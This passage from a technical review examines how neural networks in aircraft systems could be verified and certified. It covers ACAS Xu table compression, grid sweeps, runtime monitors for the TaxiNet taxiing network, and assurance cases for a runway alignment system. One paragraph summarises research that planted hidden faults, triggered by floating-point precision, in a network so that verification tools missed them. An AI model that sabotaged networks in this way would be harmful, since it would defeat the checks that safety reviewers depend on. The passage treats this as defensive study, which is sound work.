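The system has to update its advice about once a second, so even a much slower aircraft computer would have time to spare. An authority would still want the longest running time on that computer rather than the average on a desktop.

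The memory result is less convincing, because the networks save no memory on these small systems. The researchers compare their 4.8 and 223 MiB with the 4 GiB needed for the ACAS X tables, but those tables are far larger than the ones they compressed. The ACAS X tables also contain the scores, while the final networks reproduce only the winning advice. Storing that advice directly, with one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. The researchers expect a more compact format to reduce the vertical Safety Net to 20 MiB, but packing two pieces of advice into each byte would reduce the plain table to 17 MiB.

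The networks might save memory at full scale. The researchers estimate that a grid for the whole range of speeds and distances in the ACAS Xu standard would have 1.2 billion points for each horizontal network. A plain table for all 40 networks would take 48 GB. If the networks were still wrong at 0.35 percent of the points, the corrections would take about 3.5 GB in the compact format, at 21 bytes each. That is much smaller than the plain table but still does not fit in 512 MB. The researchers call their results a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified system.

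### The same advice without a network

Boniol and colleagues compress the tables without machine learning. They write each combination of inputs as 30 bits and build a *binary decision diagram*, a chart that branches on one bit at a time until it reaches the advice. The program merges identical parts of the chart into one copy. There are many of these because neighbouring situations usually call for the same advice.

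The five diagrams give exactly the same advice as the tables but take up about 12 MB instead of 4.7 GB. On four small embedded computers, they took 3 to 7 microseconds on average to return advice, compared with 72 to 514 for the neural networks. The researchers turned the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code against every table entry. The code would be tedious to review, but it contains no learned component, so the ordinary software standards apply.

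The diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to weigh several intruders at once. Adding them would make the diagrams much larger. The Safety Nets also lack the scores, because their networks learned only the winning advice. A network that reproduced the scores accurately would have an advantage here, but neither study provides one. For a single intruder, the decision diagram looks like the better choice, and a developer who prefers a network should explain why.

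### Which EASA objectives the sweep meets

The DLR researchers list eleven objectives that a Safety Net fulfils or partly addresses, all from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper. "IMP" marks objectives for the model as implemented on the aircraft.

| Objectives | Subject | The study's argument | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | Generalisation bounds | The sweep covers every grid point, so the gap is zero | Real inputs fall between grid points |
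| LM-09, LM-10, IMP-11 | Performance and requirements | Every answer matches the table | Whether the table is right, and whether the aircraft's computer gives the same answers |
| LM-12, IMP-09 | Stability | The sweep includes all edge cases on the grid | How advice changes as a real encounter crosses from one grid point to the next |
| LM-13, IMP-10 | Robustness | Range checks catch inputs outside the domain | Noisy or faulty sensors that give a wrong value inside the domain |
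| LM-16, IMP-12 | Completeness | The number of points is known and all were checked | The spaces between them |

The argument is strongest for the requirements. As the first section described, Dmitriev and colleagues refused to treat a network's weights as configuration data because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. A developer can do that for a network that only receives points from a finite list. The argument would not get around EASA's initial exclusion of levels A and B, though, which applies to the learned part however well the developer has tested it. That exclusion matters here because wrong advice from a collision avoidance system can be catastrophic.

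### Between the grid points

A sweep alone provides no evidence about the inputs it skips. The made-up network passed at every whole kilometre but failed at 1.5 km. The DLR design avoids this problem by rounding each input to the nearest grid point before checking for a correction or running the network, so the network never receives an input that the sweep left out.

This still leaves the rounding error. The horizontal grid has points at distances of 9,000 and 11,000 feet, spaced every 9 degrees of direction. An intruder at 10,000 feet may therefore appear 1,000 feet nearer or farther than it is, and up to 4.5 degrees off, which is almost 800 feet to one side. Someone still has to show that the advice, which is correct for the rounded position, is also safe for the real one.

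How much rounding changes the original system is unclear, because sources describe that system differently. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the original tables interpolate between the scores at neighbouring grid points, so rounding is a deliberate departure. Boniol and colleagues say the original chooses the nearest point, which would mean rounding changes nothing. A developer would have to check the official standard before claiming equivalence.

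The box method of Damour and colleagues covers the spaces between points, but the proofs are harder. Another option is to analyse whole encounters by calculating every position the two aircraft could reach while following the rounded advice and checking that none is a near collision. Researchers have already proved properties of this kind for the networks of the two simplified systems. Such an analysis would also test the table itself, which comparing the network with the table cannot do.

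### When the computer's arithmetic differs from the proof

Most verification tools treat arithmetic as exact, but aircraft computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 16,777,217. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network adds thousands of products, and different processors may add them in different orders, so their results may differ.

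Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that verification tools can miss faults that depend on how a computer does its arithmetic. They added a few neurons to a network that reads handwritten digits, so that the arithmetic precision or the order of additions would trigger a hidden fault. One such network read 98 percent of the digits correctly with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1 percent with 32-bit arithmetic. Each of the eight verification tools they tested missed at least two of the four kinds of hidden fault.

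These networks were sabotaged, and a developer's own network is unlikely to have been sabotaged in this way. Ordinary rounding errors matter mainly when a proof succeeds by a tiny margin. In the corrected made-up network, the lowest score is 0.1, and no plausible rounding error would make it negative. If it were 0.00000001, the proof might not hold on the aircraft. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that such errors can invalidate a tool's guarantees. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues admit that it does not guarantee a correct answer, although they monitored the error while it ran.

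The competition has had to deal with the same problem. Under earlier rules, a tool could "disprove" a property that another tool had correctly proved, using a counter-example slightly outside the allowed inputs. Since 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, a counter-example's input must satisfy the limits exactly, and a counter-example that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output no longer counts against another tool's proof.

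For an aircraft, the remedy is to keep the precision and order of every operation fixed, and to account for both in the proof. Szász and colleagues show that one common proof method is then reliable. Keeping them fixed is easier on a dedicated avionics computer than on a graphics processor that divides the work differently on each run. Integer arithmetic would also avoid the problem.

A sweep has an advantage here because the developer can repeat it on the aircraft's own computer. The repetition is necessary because two scores that are nearly equal on a desktop may rank in the opposite order on other hardware, and the stored corrections would then leave an error uncorrected. Checking all 36.5 million points of the vertical system takes about half an hour at desktop speed and would take two days on a computer a hundred times slower.

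### Why this does not carry over to cameras

ACAS Xu suits these methods unusually well. It has few inputs, all physical quantities, and its designers have already calculated the right answers. The runway sign reader, which takes whole images as input, has neither advantage. A proof can show that the sign reader's answer stays the same under small changes to one photograph, but fog or a different camera changes every pixel by a large amount.

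One way around this is to describe the images with fewer numbers. A problem in the 2026 competition uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The researchers attached a second network that generates the images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A tool can then prove a property of the steering for every value of those four numbers.

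The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce realistic images of wet taxiways, the proof does not apply to real wet taxiways, and the developer still has to show that artificial images resemble real ones.

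## A taxiing system with a run-time monitor

No one has yet proved that a network will be right about every real scene a camera may record. In *run-time assurance*, engineers assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and surround it with conventional functions that check the aircraft's behaviour and intervene before an error becomes dangerous. Researchers have studied this approach on TaxiNet, an experimental network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Boeing developed TaxiNet for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

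### From a wing camera to the steering

A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, reduced to 360 by 200 pixels, the network estimates the *cross-track error*, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the *heading error*, the angle between the aircraft and the centreline in degrees. A conventional controller turns these into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024), a study of methods for verifying networks, gives one version of the formula:

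steering angle = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error

If positive numbers mean "to the right", an aircraft 2 metres right of the centreline and parallel to it gets a steering angle of about −1.5, a gentle left turn. As the nose swings left, the heading error becomes negative and the second term straightens the aircraft out. The formula is easy to check, but it steers correctly only if the two estimates are accurate.

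### Simulated runs without a monitor

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet without a monitor in a flight simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds and started up to 8 metres from the centreline, with the aircraft pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. They then retrained the network on more varied images and repeated the test, with about 4,000 runs for the original and the first retrained version.

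| Version of the network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

The researchers deliberately chose difficult starting positions, so these are not failure rates for normal taxiing. But the network clearly caused the failures, because the controller always met the requirement when the researchers repeated the failed cases and gave it the true position. The original network did badly in dim morning light, at a crossing runway that hid the markings, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. Retraining fixed the problems with time of day and cloud, but even the version in the last row failed at the crossing.

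Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, evaluated the network on 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. Its estimates were off by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average, and it did worst where errors matter most. The network placed the aircraft on the centreline in 152 (38 percent) of the 398 images where it was actually far to the left.

They also modelled how the aircraft moves in response to such errors. The network's estimates never fell outside the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees, but the modelled aircraft could still exceed those limits because a series of plausible but wrong estimates can steer it off the taxiway. Checking only that each output is within the allowed range would therefore miss the problem.

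### Four monitors and three commands

Collins Aerospace built a run-time assurance system around a taxiing network on Boeing's platform. Its partners were Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. The system has four monitors, three of which estimate the cross-track error without using the network.

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
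|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's velocity over time | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate; it also resets the GPS monitor's position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best GPS or vision estimate | When the other two are unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To allow recovery after a temporary intervention |

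A *monitor selector* chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. A *contingency manager* then uses the aircraft's position and the point where it would stop if it braked now to choose between three commands, NORMAL, SLOW and HALT. The trusted fallback is braking, so the system doesn't need a second way to steer. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so that the aircraft doesn't stop on the runway unnecessarily.

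Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that both components meet those specifications. Such a proof can show that the selector picks the monitor with the highest stated confidence, but not that the stated confidence is correct.

### From a shadow to a stop

An invented example shows the sequence, using the steering formula above and an edge 8 metres from the centreline.

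1. The aircraft taxis along the centreline at 10 metres per second (19 knots). The network mistakes the edge of the aircraft's shadow for the centreline and reports that the aircraft is 6 metres too far left. The shadow moves with the aircraft, so the network keeps reporting 6 metres.
2. The controller steers right until the two terms of the formula cancel, at a heading error of 0.74 × 6 / 0.44, or about 10 degrees. The aircraft now drifts 1.7 metres to the right every second.
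3. The GPS monitor puts the aircraft 2 metres right of the centreline. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would take 25 metres and carry it another 4.3 metres sideways, to 6.3 metres. The contingency manager commands SLOW.
4. After 2.5 seconds the aircraft has slowed to 5 metres per second and is 5.3 metres off the centreline. The network has not recovered, so the contingency manager commands HALT.
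5. The aircraft rolls on for half a second before it brakes again, and stops 6.8 metres from the centreline.

The margin is 1.2 metres. If the system had taken one second longer to detect the drift, the aircraft would have stopped 8.5 metres from the centreline, off the edge. A developer therefore has to set both a position limit and a maximum detection delay, which depends on speed.

### What the tests measured

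Collins tested its system in simulation with networks it had deliberately trained badly. It trained one only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In the runs Collins presented, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the mechanism works, but Collins' slides don't report how often the aircraft exceeded its limits with and without monitors, how often the monitors raised false alarms, or how long they took to detect an error.

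Păsăreanu and colleagues give some figures for a different kind of safeguard. They extracted rules from TaxiNet that link certain patterns of neuron activation to large errors. If an image triggers a rule, the system discards it and takes another. It aborts after a set number of consecutive rejections.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Heading in the right category (left, straight or right) | 70% | 76% |
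| Position in the right band (of five) | 62% | 66% |
| Aircraft far left, but placed on the centreline | 38% | 32% |

In their model, the guard reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway, but it was a weak filter. The counts in their tables imply that it caught only 1,143 of the 3,333 images with the wrong heading category, about a third. It also rejected 840 images with the right category. Some of those may have had a wrong position, so the share of its 1,983 rejections that were needless could be anything up to 42 percent.

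The reported probability of aborting is very small, but it covers short runs, for example 30 steps. The guard rejects 17.9 percent of images, so if rejections are independent, the probability of the five in a row that cause an abort is 0.179⁵, or about one in 5,400 at each step. At ten images a second, a ten-minute taxi has about 4,900 steps, which means roughly one abort per taxi. If glare causes rejections to cluster, long streaks of them are even more likely.

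Boeing has also tested automatic taxiing, using a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California (Boeing, 2025). Engineers sent taxi instructions from a trailer, and the pilots either followed them by hand or switched on the automatic system. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the system used machine learning and that the trials were part of a joint project with EASA. Boeing's account gives no data on tracking errors, interventions or false alarms, so the trials add little to the statistical evidence. Boeing also says that pilots would constantly watch the aircraft, which makes the crew an important safeguard in this design.

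### A high level for the monitor, a lower one for the network

The case for certification rests on how engineers assign design assurance levels. If leaving the runway at speed would be catastrophic, a network that steers alone would need level A. With a monitor and brakes, the aircraft leaves the runway only if the network is wrong and the protection fails. For conventional designs, the SAE standards for aircraft systems already allow a lower level in such cases. If two independent functions must both go wrong, one can stay at level A while the other drops as low as level C, provided that the lower-level function's errors alone would have no worse effect than its level covers.

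This could provide a way to use machine learning, because EASA's initial exclusion covers only learned parts with items at levels A and B. It would not cover a level C network with conventional protection at level A.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes the architecture. The standard is meant for complex functions that developers have not built to the usual aerospace standards, and it offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the level that the safety assessment sets. ASTM expected applicants to use the earlier version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), as a means of compliance.

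In 2020 Collins said that getting the FAA to agree to this was a goal. Collins hoped that manufacturers of unmanned aircraft could then improve the complex function after approval without recertifying the whole vehicle. This may be the approach's main attraction for a network that needs regular retraining. An FAA employee co-wrote a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the 2021 revision, but that does not commit the agency.

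As of early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have accepted the argument for a learned component. Both have refused to relax their requirements merely because a network is part of a larger system, but that does not rule out a lower assurance level for a network checked by an independent monitor. EASA's position leaves open how a monitor affects a part's assurance level. The FAA's position comes from the case of the level D cruise adviser, which did not test the argument. Bezzecchi and colleagues list run-time monitors among the methods that the European side is still exploring. An applicant would have to negotiate the point with little guidance, since Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found relatively little in the aviation literature on how a system's architecture affects the safety requirements of its parts.

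The logic is sound if the protection works, but building the monitor to level A does not show how often it detects a real drift. Suppose aircraft are allowed to leave the runway at most once in ten million taxis, and the network alone would cause this in 0.6 percent of taxis, the rate for the best retrained version in its difficult runs. The protection can then fail in no more than one in 60,000 such events. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 180,000 independent staged events without a failure, by the formula used for the braking system.

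### Whether the monitor shares the network's weakness

A run-time monitor adds little protection if the same shadow causes both the network and the monitor to err. The monitor studied by Păsăreanu and colleagues is the most exposed to this risk because its input comes from the network's own neurons. Collins' vision monitor uses different software but still depends on visible markings. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists obscured centreline markings among the causes of a taxiing hazard on a wet runway at dusk, and those conditions could cause both monitors to fail.

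In Collins' design, an error in the vision monitor could spread to the GPS and inertial monitors, even though their sensors don't depend on light or paint. The GPS monitor adds up velocities, so its errors accumulate. A constant sideways error of 5 centimetres per second puts it 3 metres off after a minute. The system corrects this drift with the vision monitor's estimate, and the inertial monitor may also start from that estimate. A shadow that misleads the vision monitor could therefore make all three wrong by the same amount.

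A developer can reduce this risk by accepting a vision correction only when it is no larger than the expected GPS drift, or by using a precise satellite position and a surveyed map of the runway instead. The inertial monitor has to work only long enough to stop the aircraft. With an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, it would be off by about 0.1 metres after five seconds, but by 18 metres after a minute.

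A simple sensor can do the monitor's job, but the network's job is harder. The network has to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, while the monitor only has to detect a drift of several metres in time to stop. Collins asks whether engineers can always define monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network. They probably can for centreline tracking, but not for a task such as reading signs.

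### A safe fallback in every phase

An aircraft can stop safely during slow taxiing, but late in the take-off run the remaining runway may be too short, and in flight it cannot stop at all. In those cases, the monitor has to hand over to something that can keep flying the aircraft, such as a conventional autopilot or a pilot who is ready to take control. One of the basic certification questions from AVSI (2020), an aerospace research cooperative, is when this kind of architecture cannot work.

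The usual response is to allow the learned function only in phases that have a tested fallback. For TaxiNet, this could mean low-speed taxiing with working brakes. This works well for functions the aircraft can do without. Collins extended the idea to flight in its later work on collision avoidance by adding a conventional function beside the learned one. But the developer then has to certify the conventional function at the high assurance level, and the network is useful only if it performs better than that function in normal conditions.

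### When a false alarm is the danger

An aircraft that stops on an active runway may be in the path of one that is landing. The monitor's limit is therefore a compromise. Suppose the monitor takes one independent position reading a second, its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the aircraft stays on the centreline for a ten-minute taxi.

| Limit | False alarms | Extra delay in the shadow example |
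|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 1.6 per taxi | – |
| 5 metres | One in about 2,900 taxis | 1.2 seconds |

The higher limit nearly eliminates false alarms, but it adds more than one second of delay, and one second was enough to put the aircraft off the edge. Monitors that detect unusual images involve the same trade-off. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, notes that with simple methods the scores of normal and unfamiliar images often overlap significantly, so no threshold separates them cleanly.

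Collins' SLOW command is sensible because a needless slowdown does much less harm than a needless stop. A developer can also require two monitors to agree before a HALT. If each raises a false alarm in one taxi in 1,000, independently of the other, both do so in one in a million. But if each misses one real drift in 100, the pair misses about two in 100, because a miss by either one prevents the HALT. A more accurate position sensor is the better remedy, since it allows a lower limit without more false alarms.

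## A runway alignment system at the highest criticality: the written safety argument

The taxiing system in the previous section could fall back on its brakes. But an aircraft that has just touched down may need several hundred metres to stop, and something has to steer it until then. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) ask what a developer would have to argue before neural networks could help with that steering. The researchers, from GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, assumed level A for their hypothetical system because they wanted a hard test for their method. The FAA sponsored the study and published it in July 2026, with a notice that it is not FAA policy.

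The method produces the outline of an *assurance case*. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) quotes a definition of an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will work as intended in a defined environment. Paul and colleagues concentrate on the argument. They chose the alignment system from four candidates by scoring each on weighted criteria. The complexity of the AI and the chance of publishing the results each had a weight of 9, safety criticality had a weight of 1, and the maturity of existing verification evidence had a weight of 0.

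### Steering after touchdown

The system works in four steps:

1. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, film the runway.
2. Behind each camera, an input filter rejects images unlike the training data. From the remaining images, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it.
3. The flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and decides on a correction.
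4. The autopilot carries it out.

In one version a pilot can override the autopilot (EASA's Level 2), and in the other no human is involved (Level 3B).

The hazard assessment covers two failures of the whole system, both catastrophic. Steering is lost if all three channels stop giving data, and it is wrong if their combined data mislead the flight management system. The researchers then list two causes inside a channel. The network may give a wrong answer because an image is noisy or tilted in a way that training did not include. It may also give no answer because the images have changed over time, for example after a camera is recalibrated, and the filter rejects them. The filter thus replaces a possible wrong answer with a missing one. If fog makes all three filters reject their images, the aircraft loses its steering.

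The researchers took the network and its images from earlier work. The images come from a flight simulator and show one runway, at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, as seen from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna Caravan. Software shrinks each image to a grid of 8 by 16 numbers. The builders trained one network for each of four conditions and a fifth on all of them together, using 179,327 images. The table gives the average squared error on test images, with position and angle errors combined.

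| Network trained on | Error in the three daytime conditions | Error at night |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3–4.7 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.3–3.9 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 1.2–3.9 | 78.5 |
| Night | 58.1–71.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 2.7–3.7 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues chose the last network and say its results show that it can generalise across conditions. That claim is generous, because the network was trained on all four conditions. The three daytime networks are a better test of unfamiliar conditions, and their errors at night were 21 to 67 times as large as in the condition they were trained on.

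Even the chosen network's error is four to six times as large at night as by day. If the figures are in metres and degrees, 15.7 could mean a typical error of 4 degrees in heading and none in position. An aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second (58 knots) and pointing 4 degrees off the centreline moves sideways about 2 metres every second.

The images also come from a dataset made for taxiing, so they may not resemble the view during a fast landing roll. The study presents no results for a nose or left-wing camera, or for a second runway.

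### Three properties in place of a list of steps

Many of DO-178C's objectives do not suit a neural network. The FAA began looking for a more flexible approach in 2016, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). The result is the *Overarching Properties*, three claims about the finished product that a developer has to justify. The landing-gear warning from the first section illustrates them.

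- *Intent*: the written requirements correctly and completely express what the product should do. Someone has to justify 500 feet as the right height for the warning.
- *Correctness*: the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions. The small network that switched at 498 feet does not.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact. A leftover branch that mutes the warning above 200 knots would violate this.

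A DO-178C objective specifies the work to be done, such as measuring which code the tests reached. Under the properties, the developer chooses the evidence and has to explain why it is enough. Code coverage could still support a claim of innocuity for ordinary software, but a neural network would need other evidence.

The properties allow this freedom, but the 2021 white paper calls them too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance until someone refines them. In slides from September 2024, the FAA (2024) still listed their verification as a subject for research. In 2026, Paul and colleagues described the properties as under consideration by the FAA and NASA.

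Paul and colleagues' refinement applies only to the filter and the network. The cameras, flight management system and autopilot can stay under the existing standards. This division is sensible, but it makes the argument for the network depend on other equipment.

### From the claim of innocuity to the evidence

Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can point to the part of a network that no requirement calls for. The researchers therefore argue indirectly. In simplified form, the argument runs:

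```
Claim:    The neural component possesses innocuity.
Reason:   If engineers have found every way it can cause harm,
          and have dealt with each one, no harmful part remains.
Premises: C1. The safety assessment identifies all the
              component's failure conditions.
          C2. Requirements on the component, or on the equipment
              that receives its output, mitigate each of them.
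```

The logic is sound, so the conclusion depends on whether the premises are true. The evidence for C1 is the hazard assessment, but the researchers acknowledge that their list of failure conditions is incomplete and that it is hard to prove such a list complete for a system operating in the real world.

The paper's table of causes omits one failure that the paper discusses at length. A network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary image because that image was not in its training data. The filter will accept the image, and nothing else in the channel can reveal the error.

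This problem led the researchers to change C2. Their earlier study, reported in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), concerned a level D battery monitor for a flight recorder's backup power supply. There, requirements on the neural component itself had to mitigate every failure. For the alignment system, they concluded this was impossible, so they used three channels and required the flight management system to announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

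The argument from C2 to this requirement has several weaknesses. Suppose the nose channel correctly reports an angle of 0 degrees, but a reflection on a wet runway causes both wing channels to report 4 degrees. The requirement calls for no announcement because two channels agree.

The delay may also be too long, but the study gives no cycle time. At ten cycles a second, the announcement comes after one second, when the aircraft in the earlier example has drifted 2 metres. At one cycle a second, it comes after ten seconds, when the aircraft has drifted 21 metres, enough to leave a runway 30 metres wide.

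Most importantly, an announcement only replaces wrong steering with a loss of steering, which the hazard assessment also classes as catastrophic. A pilot might take over in the Level 2 version, but nobody is there to respond in the Level 3B version. The study describes no other way to steer.

Three channels may not be enough even if their errors are independent. If each channel gives a badly wrong answer in one landing in 1,000, at least two will do so together in about three landings per million. For a one-hour flight, that is 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The aircraft would steer wrongly if the two wrong answers agreed, and would have no reliable steering if they differed.

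The researchers call the three channels a simple, notional example, so a real developer would be expected to do better. But their argument requires only that suitable requirements on the flight management system *exist*. It relies on conventional certification to check that the system meets those requirements, and that check cannot correct a badly chosen one.

The requirement for noisy or tilted images is flawed in a different way because it specifies only what goes into the training data. Developers must include all known natural variations that can affect the output, but they could add thousands of foggy images and still have a network that fails in fog. A requirement on the network's behaviour, such as keeping the error below 1 degree when visibility is 800 metres, would be easier to connect to safety. The researchers say judging the quality of their requirement was outside the study's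 scope.

### The premises that remain unproved

The other two properties have premises of their own. The table simplifies them and compares each with the evidence in the study.

| Property | Premise | Evidence in the study | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable | Sample requirements for the angle | A limit on the error, and a requirement for the distance from the centreline |
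| Intent | The training data suit the operating conditions and contain no bad samples | Simulated images of one runway in four conditions | Real images, other runways, rain and snow |
| Intent | The network is used only within its intended scope | An input filter in the design | A way to define which images the filter should reject |
| Correctness | The data used for final checks represent the operating conditions | None | A practical test of whether they do |
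| Correctness | The network and its version on the aircraft meet the requirements | Average errors on simulated images | Results from aircraft hardware, judged against a limit |
| Innocuity | The assessment identifies all failure conditions | A partial list | A reason to believe that a longer list is complete |
| Innocuity | Requirements mitigate each failure | Three channels and an announcement | The rate of shared errors, and a safe response |

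The researchers acknowledge most of these omissions. Their open questions include how to define unsuitable images, how to test whether data are representative, how to detect a network's failures in flight, and how to give a network a failure probability like that of a conventional sensor. Testing alone cannot practically establish the failure probability needed at level A, as explained in the section on emergency braking.

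Paul and colleagues have shown that engineers can write down what they would need to establish about a learned component at level A. They did not set out to establish it for the component in the runway alignment system, and they have not done so.

Some of the method is already useful, such as the requirement to use separate data for developing the network and for its final checks. The researchers want neither activity to have access to the other's data. This separation would have prevented the developers of the runway sign reader from tuning their network to the test images. The alignment network's 26,396 test images would make a weak final check because they come from the same simulated runway as the training data.

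The new study is least helpful on what makes level A different. For the level D battery monitor, the researchers dropped two of their eleven premises and supported most of the others with reviews. To support C1, for example, a reviewer would confirm that the safety assessment had identified all failure modes. At level A, one reviewer's confirmation would hardly be enough, but the new study does not specify what would be. Under its approach, each developer would write a plan suited to the assurance level, so the strictness of the argument depends on a document that does not yet exist.

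### The evidence NASA recommends

NASA researchers began by listing the evidence. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) treats six kinds as necessary: the system and its operating conditions, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. It defines evidence as a record from development together with a checkable statement about it. By that definition, a folder of test images is not evidence until the developer adds a claim such as "these images cover every listed combination of light and distance".

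They judge some methods to be better developed than others. Conventional processes can handle much of the work around the network, including implementing it in software or hardware and integrating it into the aircraft. Methods aimed at the network itself are more limited.

| Method | What it can support | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Formal analysis of requirements | The requirements do not conflict | Hard for components with non-linear behaviour unless engineers split up the problem |
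| Proof of local robustness | The answer stays the same near a chosen input | Size and complexity restrict proofs for large networks |
| Coverage of requirements by data | The data contain an example of each way to satisfy a requirement | Applies only to requirements written in formal logic |
| Tests on separate data | The network works on new inputs | The test data only stand in for real operation |
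| System model built from measured error rates | The aircraft as a whole meets a requirement | The error rates must come from representative data |

Verification tools have improved since 2024, as the section on collision avoidance described, but mostly for narrow properties of large image networks.

Formal analysis of requirements is worth doing early because it needs no trained network. Agogino and colleagues call requirements *consistent* if some input allows a system to meet them all, and *realisable* if every possible input does. In the alignment study, one requirement is that each channel must compute the angle during approach and landing, with no exception for images that the filter rejects. If engineers also wrote the filter's task as a requirement, the two would be consistent, because a channel can meet both when the image is clear, but not realisable, because a channel computes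 no angle from a rejected image. Engineers would then have to decide how long a channel may go without computing an angle.

Agogino and colleagues also recommend sorting inputs by their relation to the operational design domain. *Edge* and *corner cases* lie at its limits, and *outliers* lie outside it. A *novelty* is an input that engineers have put on the wrong side of the boundary. For the alignment system, a wet runway at night might be a novelty if the developers excluded it as too rare but aircraft then landed in those conditions every winter. Finding novelties means questioning the domain itself. Paul and colleagues require this in their premises about data but do not explain how to do it.

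*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which the FAA published in June 2026, reviews verification and validation methods and ways to reduce the remaining risk, including run-time monitors. It concludes that safety-critical uses still require significant advances in assurance frameworks and certification processes. It calls for AI-specific standards, better ways to manage a model's uncertainty, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The project ended in September 2024, so these conclusions may not reflect the latest tools.

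The harder question is how much evidence is enough, which Neogi (2024) raised at an FAA technical meeting that March in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*. Agogino and colleagues expressly leave it aside, along with how to set a component's criticality. A level A applicant can therefore use their list to see which subjects to cover, but a level D applicant would get the same list.

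### The dispute over assurance cases

Supporters of assurance cases say that writing out the argument reveals gaps that a checklist misses. The runway sign reader is evidence for their view, because no level D objective required its developers to explain why about 50 real images were enough. In an assurance case, they would have had to give a reason, and a reviewer could have rejected it.

In the alignment study, working through the safety argument also led the researchers to add channels and to use the flight management system to help catch errors. These changes improved the design, though the existing rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would probably have ruled out a single channel anyway.

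It also led them to require that images be processed in flight exactly as they were in development. The network's builders divided each image into boxes of 256 pixels and averaged only the 16 brightest in each. Suppose a white line fills 16 pixels of a box at full brightness, and the dark runway around it has a brightness of 0.3. The network was trained on a value of 1.0 for that box. If the aircraft's software averaged all 256 pixels, the value would be 0.34 and the line would almost disappear, even though the network could still pass every laboratory test.

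Critics reply that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. The people who write them want to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and interpret doubtful results favourably. The night-time results may be a small example. Paul and colleagues cite them as evidence that the network generalises, but a sceptic could use the same numbers to argue for banning the system at night. Since the requirements set no limit on the error, the safety argument gives no basis for choosing between these interpretations.

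The other criticism is that authorities will struggle to judge such arguments consistently. Two assessors might agree that test data must represent the operating conditions, but one might ask for data covering every pair of conditions and the other for data covering every combination, which takes far more data. The objectives in DO-178C also require judgement, but authorities and companies have had decades to agree on what they mean.

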